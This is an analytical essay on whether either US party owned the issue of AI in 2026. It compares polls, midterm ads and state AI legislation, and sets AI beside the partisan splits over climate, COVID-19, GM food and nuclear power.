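A party that owned the issue of AI should lead in most polls, keep its lead for years and win over some people outside its own ranks. Neither party met this standard in 2026. A New York Times and Siena College poll released on September 15 put Republicans ahead by two points, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes as within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, though its public summary gave no figure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a late-September AP-NORC poll found the parties almost level. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put Democrats nine points ahead.

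Two polls from the spring had also been close, one by NBC News, which The Greek Courier reposted, and one by Fox News (2026).

| Poll (2026) | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | The Greek Courier | 19% | 20% | 61% | −1 |
| Fox News, April 17–20 | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% | +5 |
| New York Times and Siena, released September 15 | Rothschild | 40% | 42% | 18% | −2 |
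| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Labow | 23% | 21% | 56% | +2 |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | Navigator Research | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |

"Everyone else" includes people who trust neither party, trust both equally or aren't sure. That group ranges from 3% to 61%, varying far more than the lead does. The main reason must be how the pollsters asked the question, which can make the same kind of voter look loyal in one poll and disillusioned in another. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. AP-NORC let people answer "neither" or "both equally". Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in that poll thought their own party better equipped, while roughly three in ten of each said neither party was.

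Pressing people to choose can also change which party is ahead. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 56% chose neither side. If the pollster had insisted on a choice and the 56% had split 33 to 23 for the Democrats, Democrats would have led 56 to 44. If they had split 30 to 26 for the Republicans, Republicans would have led 51 to 49. The result depends mostly on people with no firm view of the parties on AI, who will probably answer based on how they feel about the parties in general.

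In 2026 that should have helped the Democrats, but Republicans led by two points on AI in the Times poll. It was the only subject on which they were ahead. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit, so Republicans did about 10 points better on AI than on the average of those four. Some voters may associate Republicans with business and new technology. The Republican lead on AI was 14 points among men and 15 among people aged 45 to 64, but the party trailed by 6 points among women and by 32 among voters under 30.

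Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans" rather than the Republican Party, and Trump's ratings on AI were poor. But naming him doesn't seem to have lowered the Republican share much, since at 23% it was slightly higher than in the AP-NORC poll. The Democratic share differed by nine points between the two polls. Some of AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted both parties equally, and Navigator's results include no such group. Navigator also advises progressives on their messages, so it has a stake in the subject. A pollster's leanings don't explain Rasmussen's result, however, because its polls have often been more favorable to Republicans than other pollsters' have.

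People can also mean opposite things by "handling" AI. Someone who wants the United States to build AI quickly might trust Republicans to handle it, while someone who wants strict rules might trust Democrats. Pew instead asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, and 51% said neither.

Timing might also explain the swing between the Times and Rasmussen polls. The Times published its poll the morning after Trump called the risks of AI a hoax, so few if any of its respondents could have reacted to him. Rasmussen began interviewing the day after that. Voters may have moved towards the Democrats in between, but AP-NORC started its interviews four days after Rasmussen finished and found a lead of only two points. Any such move would have had to fade very quickly, so differences in wording seem more likely to explain most of the disagreement.

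Opinion of AI itself was unsettled that autumn. Among Republicans, Navigator's measure of net favorability, the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one, was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. Shortly before the October survey, Trump had hosted technology executives at a summit and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. He had also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so these events probably don't explain the whole rebound. A reputation in Petrocik's sense takes years to build, and voters whose net view of AI can move 16 points in a month haven't yet decided which party should deal with it.

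Unlike the partisan gap over climate, the gap over AI opened before either party owned the issue. Democrats had the better reputation on the environment well before the public divided over global warming. In early March 2026, Democrats were already 23 points more likely than Republicans to view AI negatively, while NBC found voters split 19% to 20% over which party was better at dealing with it. Ownership could still widen the AI gap, but it can't have started it.

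### Advertising on an issue that few people vote on

Democrats tried to win the issue during the midterm campaign. In late October the Democratic group Tomorrow Together launched $4 million of ads in four competitive House districts, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked the four Republican incumbents for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). The group chose the vote as its target because its polls suggested that voters cared more about attempts to block state rules than about data centers.

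A Democrat could fairly blame the four incumbents for this vote, but would find it harder to argue that Republicans as a party opposed state rules. The ban was one provision in a huge bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there. Almost every Republican senator, including Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor, later voted to remove it from the bill.

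Tomorrow Together also commissioned polls from Workbench Strategy, which found that voters in the four districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable. Curi sees a shift in opinion from the national polls, in which Americans were unsure whom to trust. But the results may differ only because the polls asked different questions. Asking who would hold executives accountable implies that the executives are the problem, and Democrats have a longer record of regulating companies. The result is useful to a campaign because it identifies the version of the issue on which Democrats are strongest, but it doesn't show that they own the issue of AI as a whole.

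Democrats also lacked a common position to advertise. Rothschild described them in September as "all over the map", eager to call AI urgent but without a shared plan. On health care, by contrast, Democrats' ads can remind voters of Medicare and the Affordable Care Act, but ads can't easily make up for the lack of such a record.

Few people seem to have based their vote on AI in any case. Mills reports that after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. In an earlier survey, which the news outlet Puck (2026) published in July, 2% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% put it second. Cost of living came first, with 29% naming it the biggest issue and 45% placing it in their top two.

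Asking people to name the single biggest issue understates how many of them care about AI. Majorities in all four of Workbench's districts said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, and local opponents of data centers won nearly every ballot contest that November. Both results are compatible with Buchanan's 1%, because a voter can dislike a candidate's position on AI and still decide on the price of groceries. Buchanan's respondents also ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Because that question named the Democrats, it can't show whether respondents would have preferred Republicans to do it.

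By Petrocik's logic, Democrats would gain little from owning AI while so few people base their vote on it. But an issue can divide the parties deeply even when very few voters make it their top priority, as climate change has, and AI could do the same. In the Puck survey, only 2% of people chose the environment and climate change first, no more than chose AI, and only 6% chose it first or second. Yet Democrats and Republicans differ by 54 points on whether global warming has begun.

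### How AI bills became partisan in the states

The most detailed study of how politicians divide over AI concerns state legislators. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 of them, and 129 offices in 44 states completed a survey. The researchers also used committee hearings, testimony and votes to follow the debates over five laws passed between 2019 and 2022, one in Idaho and two each in Illinois and Colorado.

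The parties agreed in general terms. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, rather than a problem that would be fairly easy to address. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties were much further apart on some uses of AI than on others.

| Use of AI | Democrats who said risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who said so | Party gap |
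|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Personalized recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% | +5 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

The widest gaps are on defense and policing, which the parties disagreed about long before AI. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the parties could cooperate on AI more easily while neither owned the issue, and that it became partisan when a bill brought in a subject one party owned. The bills they followed illustrate their four "partisan triggers."

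Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool can affect party support for AI rules. In 2019 the state required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. One Republican called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill", and both parties supported it. Two years later an amendment required companies that relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to a state agency. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it imposed no penalty and a Republican spoke for it. The amendment also addressed racial bias rather than secrecy, so the policy tool wasn't the only difference between the two measures.

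Two AI bills in Colorado drew different witnesses and different votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Several Republicans voted for it, including some who had opposed the insurance bill.

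The Idaho law is the clearest example of subsystem shopping, the search for a favorable policy area. Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have required proof that such software was free of bias. In committee, another Republican denied that the racial bias existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said the bail system itself was the real injustice.

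Chaney and his allies then stopped asking legislators to agree about race and complained instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used to make decisions about Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. This moved the debate from criminal justice to the government's use of secret software, which legislators of both parties could object to. Chaney removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, kept a rule opening it to public inspection, and won a unanimous vote.

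The bill also had help from bail insurers, who stood to lose business if the software let more defendants go home without bail. The head of their trade group helped draft the bill and testified for it. His support may have made it easier for Republicans to vote for regulation. The agreement required a compromise, and people who mainly wanted to prevent racial bias got a law that only made it easier to look for.

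Fewer than 2% of the legislators answered the survey, and those who reply to an email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. The small sample is a bigger problem. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error for a gap between the parties is roughly 18 points, even if the sample was otherwise perfect. The gaps on weapons and policing are large enough to trust, but the gap on jobs is not. Where the survey found no significant difference, there could easily have been a real one of 10 points.

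The bills are stronger evidence because they record what legislators did. But Colorado's two debates differed in subject, witnesses and the businesses affected, so nobody can tell which difference led Republicans to support the bill. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so their cases would not include any bill that a trigger kept from passing.

The study covers only events from before ChatGPT became famous. The legislators were arguing about bail, hiring, insurance and cameras, and nobody in these debates was trying to prevent human extinction. The developers were poorly organized then, whereas in 2026 their super PACs were spending millions of dollars. The study is a good guide to how a narrow AI bill can gain or lose a party's support, but a much weaker guide to how voters come to think AI is dangerous.

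### Attaching AI to China

AI can divide the parties without either one owning the issue, if politicians attach it to subjects on which the parties already differ. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats and Republicans differed on two such subjects. Limiting environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, and competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans. The two groups gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

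Democrats clearly own the issue of the environment. Republicans' hold on competition with China is less secure. They have long had the better reputation on national security, but Rasmussen Reports had Democrats ahead on it in the autumn of 2026. Republican voters care more about the contest with China, but that doesn't mean the whole country trusts their party to win it.

In the September Politico poll that Goddard reports, most people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down and risk the country's lead. Two people can both think AI might kill everyone, yet one wants American companies to slow down, while the other expects China to carry on regardless and would rather the United States developed the technology first. Talk of China could therefore produce a party gap on policy without changing what either party believes about the danger.

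Wanting to race China might change people's beliefs about AI's risks over time. Someone who has decided that the country must race has a reason to hope that racing is safe, and may start to believe it. The Politico poll can't show whether this happens, because it was a single survey. AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI development probably mixes attitudes toward racing with beliefs about risk. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points, but some of the Republicans who disagreed may have been thinking of China rather than doubting the risks.

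Rejecting the argument about China doesn't make someone trust the Democrats either. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who calls herself "kind of moderate", told Ortutay and Sanders that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation and couldn't see why China's conduct should decide America's. Asked about the other party, she said, "I don't think the Democrats would do a better job per se."

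## Risks that split the parties and risks that did not

Climate change had all five drivers at once, so it is a poor guide to which of them mattered. Leaders' cues might have divided the parties on their own, or a split might need three drivers together. AI has only some of the drivers, so it is hard to predict from climate change whether AI will split the parties.

Forecasters also chose climate change as a precedent because it polarized, but many scientific questions never did. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues*, published in 2015, analyzed opinion on 22 science issues. Democrats were 44 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that humans were warming the Earth. But the parties did not differ on using animals in research, early access to experimental drugs or the safety of genetically modified (GM) food. Pew also found that 87% of Democrats and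 88% of Republicans thought childhood vaccines were generally safe.

Someone who studies only polarized issues may find rival party cues behind every one of them, but won't learn how often politicians disagree about a risk without dividing the public. Comparing climate change with COVID-19, GM food and nuclear power reduces this problem but can't remove it.

### COVID-19

In early February 2020, soon after the United States confirmed its first cases of COVID-19, Gallup found that 30% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats worried that they or a relative would be exposed to the virus. A month later, 42% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats were worried. Worry had risen in both parties, but about four times as much among Democrats. The party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) had moved from −4 points to +31, almost as far as the climate gap moved between 1997 and 2008. Gallup changed the wording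 slightly between the two polls, but this is unlikely to explain a 35-point shift.

The virus reached some heavily Democratic cities early, so greater danger might explain why Democrats took it more seriously. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, tested this with a survey of 3,000 adults from March 20 to 23, 2020. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with other people, even after controlling for age, education, income, state and how urban their county was. Controlling for news habits, local deaths and local policy did not consistently remove the party differences either. By July, 46% of Democrats in counties with few deaths saw the virus as a major threat to their own health, compared with 32% of Republicans in the worst-hit counties, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans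 remain far less likely than Democrats to view COVID-19* (2020).

Party leaders had given the public different accounts of the virus. The Trump administration compared it to seasonal flu as early as January, and conservative media also disputed health experts' warnings. In Congress, Democrats tweeted more about public health and workers, and Republicans more about China and reopening the economy. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* recounts that researchers could tell a tweet's party from its content 76% of the time. Yet the comparisons to flu began before the party gap opened, and they had made no visible difference by early February. The parties moved apart once the virus was spreading at home and almost everyone was following the news. Cues about AI may likewise have little effect until people feel that AI matters to their own lives.

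COVID-19 did not cause the same party split in Canada. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the Canadian parliament and found none, from any party, that called the concern exaggerated. They also surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April. After accounting for ideology and demographics, they found no significant difference in how serious supporters of the three main national parties thought the virus was. Ideology did make some difference, with consistently left-wing people rating the threat at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consistently right-wing people rating it at 0.71.

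This comparison comes closest to testing leaders' cues on their own, and it supports the view that they matter a great deal. But Canada also has different media and health systems, and the survey covers only the first weeks. Canadian politicians did not stay united, and in early 2022 some Conservatives backed the truckers who blockaded central Ottawa over vaccine rules.

The party more worried about pandemics changes in the United States. Gadarian and colleagues note that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about Ebola when Barack Obama was president. Gallup suggested that Republicans worried less about COVID-19 because they trusted the government's response. In March 2020, 85% of them were confident in it, compared with 43% of Democrats. Greater trust in a government led by their own party would also explain why Republicans worried more about AI under Joe Biden and Democrats worried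 more under Donald Trump.

The partisan gap over the coronavirus also depended on the kind of harm. In July 2020, Pew found that 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health, while 88% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans called it a major threat to the economy. If AI follows this pattern, the parties could stay close on job losses while moving apart on the risk of extinction.

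### Genetically modified food

GM food had a powerful industry behind it and a worried public, but almost no party gap. In Pew Research Center's 2015 report *Public Opinion About Food*, 57% of adults called GM food generally unsafe to eat and 37% called it safe. Two-thirds thought scientists did not clearly understand its effects on health. Men were 19 points more likely than women to call it safe, while Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. In 2016, Pew found that 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods.

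Public fear of genetically modified crops threatened companies such as Monsanto, which sold seeds for them and a weedkiller that many of them can survive. But politicians did not divide neatly along party lines. Members of both parties voted for and against the national labeling law that Obama signed in 2016.

Pesticides, a closely related risk, did produce a modest gap between the parties. In the 2015 report, 39% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said food grown with pesticides was safe. Pesticides had been an environmental cause since the 1960s, so the Democrats' association with environmental issues may have affected opinion about pesticides more than opinion about modified seeds. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

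The weedkiller glyphosate, sold as Roundup, is a more recent test of a president's influence. In February 2026 Trump signed an order to protect its production. That April the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,639 adults and found that 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats favored banning it on American crops, so the order evidently hadn't made Republicans much more favorable to glyphosate than Democrats. One likely reason is that 83% of the public had heard little or nothing about glyphosate in recent months. Another is that Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., defended the order but said glyphosate was not a good thing to have in food.

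Populist anger about food is also common to both parties. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is* (2026) reports that 44% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans put large food corporations among those most to blame for unsafe food. Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on the issue. In an April 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, 31% of voters said they trusted Democrats on the safety of food additives and pesticides, 27% said Republicans and 31% said neither.

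Trust in the regulator has nevertheless changed with the party in the White House. After Trump returned to office, the share of Democrats confident that the federal government keeps food safe fell from 74% in 2024 to 48%, while the share of Republicans rose from 50% to 62%, according to a Gallup poll reported by Food Safety News. Yet in 2026 about half of each party still believed that glyphosate causes cancer. The parties can therefore switch positions on whether to trust the government and still agree about a danger.

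### Nuclear power

For decades, Republicans have supported nuclear power more than Democrats have. Most polls ask whether people support it rather than whether they think it is dangerous, so the gap is only partly about risk. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 44% of those who opposed new plants gave safety as their main reason.

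The partisan gap on nuclear power varies with the question and the pollster. In March 2025, 46% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans favored using nuclear energy, a gap of 28 points, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* When Pew asked a few weeks later about building more plants, Republican support was 17 points higher than Democratic support. A year later, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 42% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the narrowest gap for any of six energy sources. Because the questions differ, these three figures don't show that the parties were converging. In Pew's own series, support has risen about 15 points in both parties since 2020, so the gap has barely changed.

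According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, prominent people began to split over nuclear power in the 1960s based on whether they distrusted large, hierarchical institutions, and the public followed them even though most people rarely thought about the subject. The institute favors nuclear power, so it has a reason to treat opposition as something people picked up from others. But an academic paper, *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, similarly proposes that some elite groups' concern about new technologies partly stood in for wider criticism of American society.

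A president could not easily change this divide once it existed. Biden promoted nuclear energy and put billions of dollars into it, yet in 2022 Gallup found that 39% of Democrats favored it, compared with 60% of Republicans. That 21-point gap was close to the average of the previous two decades. Gallup linked it to long-standing opposition from environmental groups that lean Democratic. Support for nuclear power later rose in both parties.

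### Which drivers go with a split?

In this table, "yes" means that a driver was present and set the parties against each other, so an industry with supporters in both parties counts as "no". The entries are judgments, and a reader could fairly dispute several of them.

| Risk | Party gap | Leaders' cues | Industry stakes | Partisan media | Populist framing | Issue ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
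| Climate change | +54 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | +39 (July 2020) | Yes | No | Yes | Later | No |
| GM food | +1 (2016) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power | −17 (2025) | Yes, at first | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| AI | +24 (September 2026) | Yes, but Republicans disagree | Mostly no | Partly | No | No |

The gaps between the parties are in the belief that global warming has begun, that COVID-19 was a major threat to public health, that GM food is worse for health, that the country should build more nuclear plants, and that the risks of AI are very serious.

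The parties can apparently split over a risk without an industry allied with one of them. Lockdowns hurt many businesses, but no single industry had spent years paying for doubt about coronaviruses when the parties split over Covid. GM food shows that a rich and threatened industry doesn't always cause a split, at least when it has support in both parties. The Covid case weakens one argument against the forecast based on climate, that opinion on AI won't divide because AI companies give money to both parties.

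Populist framing and issue ownership also seem unnecessary for a party split. Populist anger at lockdowns and health officials grew mostly after the COVID-19 gap had opened, and the Tea Party arrived after the climate gap opened. Democrats had the better reputation on health care in 2020, but the reversal over Ebola suggests that this advantage didn't extend to epidemics. Partisan media may also be unnecessary, because if Breakthrough's history is right, the parties began to split over climate before Fox News launched in 1996.

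That leaves disagreement between leaders, the only driver that was present in all three older splits and absent from the case where the parties didn't split. It may be necessary, but some forms of it aren't enough to split the parties. Few people noticed Trump's order on glyphosate, and Democrats didn't follow Biden on nuclear power. AI doesn't fit this explanation perfectly either, because the parties had moved apart months before Trump called its risks a hoax. His earlier orders and his alliance with the industry may have been enough of a cue.

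Four past cases are too few to prove much of this. Five drivers that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so the cases leave at least 28 combinations unobserved. A driver could also match the pattern of three splits and one non-split by chance. If it had no effect and a 50% chance of being present in each case, it would match one time in 16. With five such drivers, the probability that at least one matches is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

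GM food also differs from the other cases in ways the table leaves out. It never dominated the news for months, and nobody asked Americans to close their businesses or pay more for electricity because of it. The parties may have agreed about it because it mattered too little to argue over, as Noel's forecast would imply, or because there were no rival cues. We can't separate these explanations with only one issue that didn't split.

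Which of the split cases AI resembles may matter more. If worry about AI works like worry about epidemics, Republicans could become the more worried party again under a Democratic president. If it works like opinion on nuclear power, Democrats could remain the more worried party through several presidencies, even if a Democratic president embraced AI. The party gap on AI has already reversed once, which is more like the pattern for epidemics. But opinion from those first few years may be a poor guide, because AI had not yet become a party issue.

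### Left and right in other countries

If left-wing people were naturally more worried about AI than right-wing people, the difference should appear in other countries too. If it appears only in the United States, American party politics is a more likely cause.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether AI requires regulation. The American average was 5.40, between Germany's 5.30 and Britain's 5.54. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on the left or right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Across the seven countries, left-wing people scored only 0.13 points higher than right-wing people after accounting for other characteristics, and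 neither group differed significantly from the center. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

The survey also included an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were about 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and left and right hardly differed in this preference. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that the left would more strongly prefer rules written by governments, but they found only a modest difference.

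These results fit the view that AI doesn't inherently divide left from right, but they don't show that AI policy was free of ideology in every country. The United States supplied about a seventh of the sample. If American left-wingers had been 0.9 points more supportive of regulation than right-wingers, and the other six countries had no difference, the combined figure would have been only about 0.13. Combining the countries could also hide opposite patterns. The survey measured ideology on three economic questions rather than party, and support for regulation rather than belief in the danger. It came just before the 2026 polls in which American Democrats were clearly more worried.

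Two earlier surveys support the same conclusion. In the 2024 experiment in three countries, people on the left and right responded similarly to speeches about AI. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, people who expected AI to replace workers leaned right in the United States but left in Canada, so the same fear can be associated with either side.

Lundgren and Tallberg's data could provide a sharper test. They interviewed at least 2,000 people in each country, enough to compare left and right within Germany, Britain and the United States. A wide gap between left and right in the United States, with none in Germany or Britain, would be good evidence that the American divide had begun by the end of 2025 and that it came from something in American politics.
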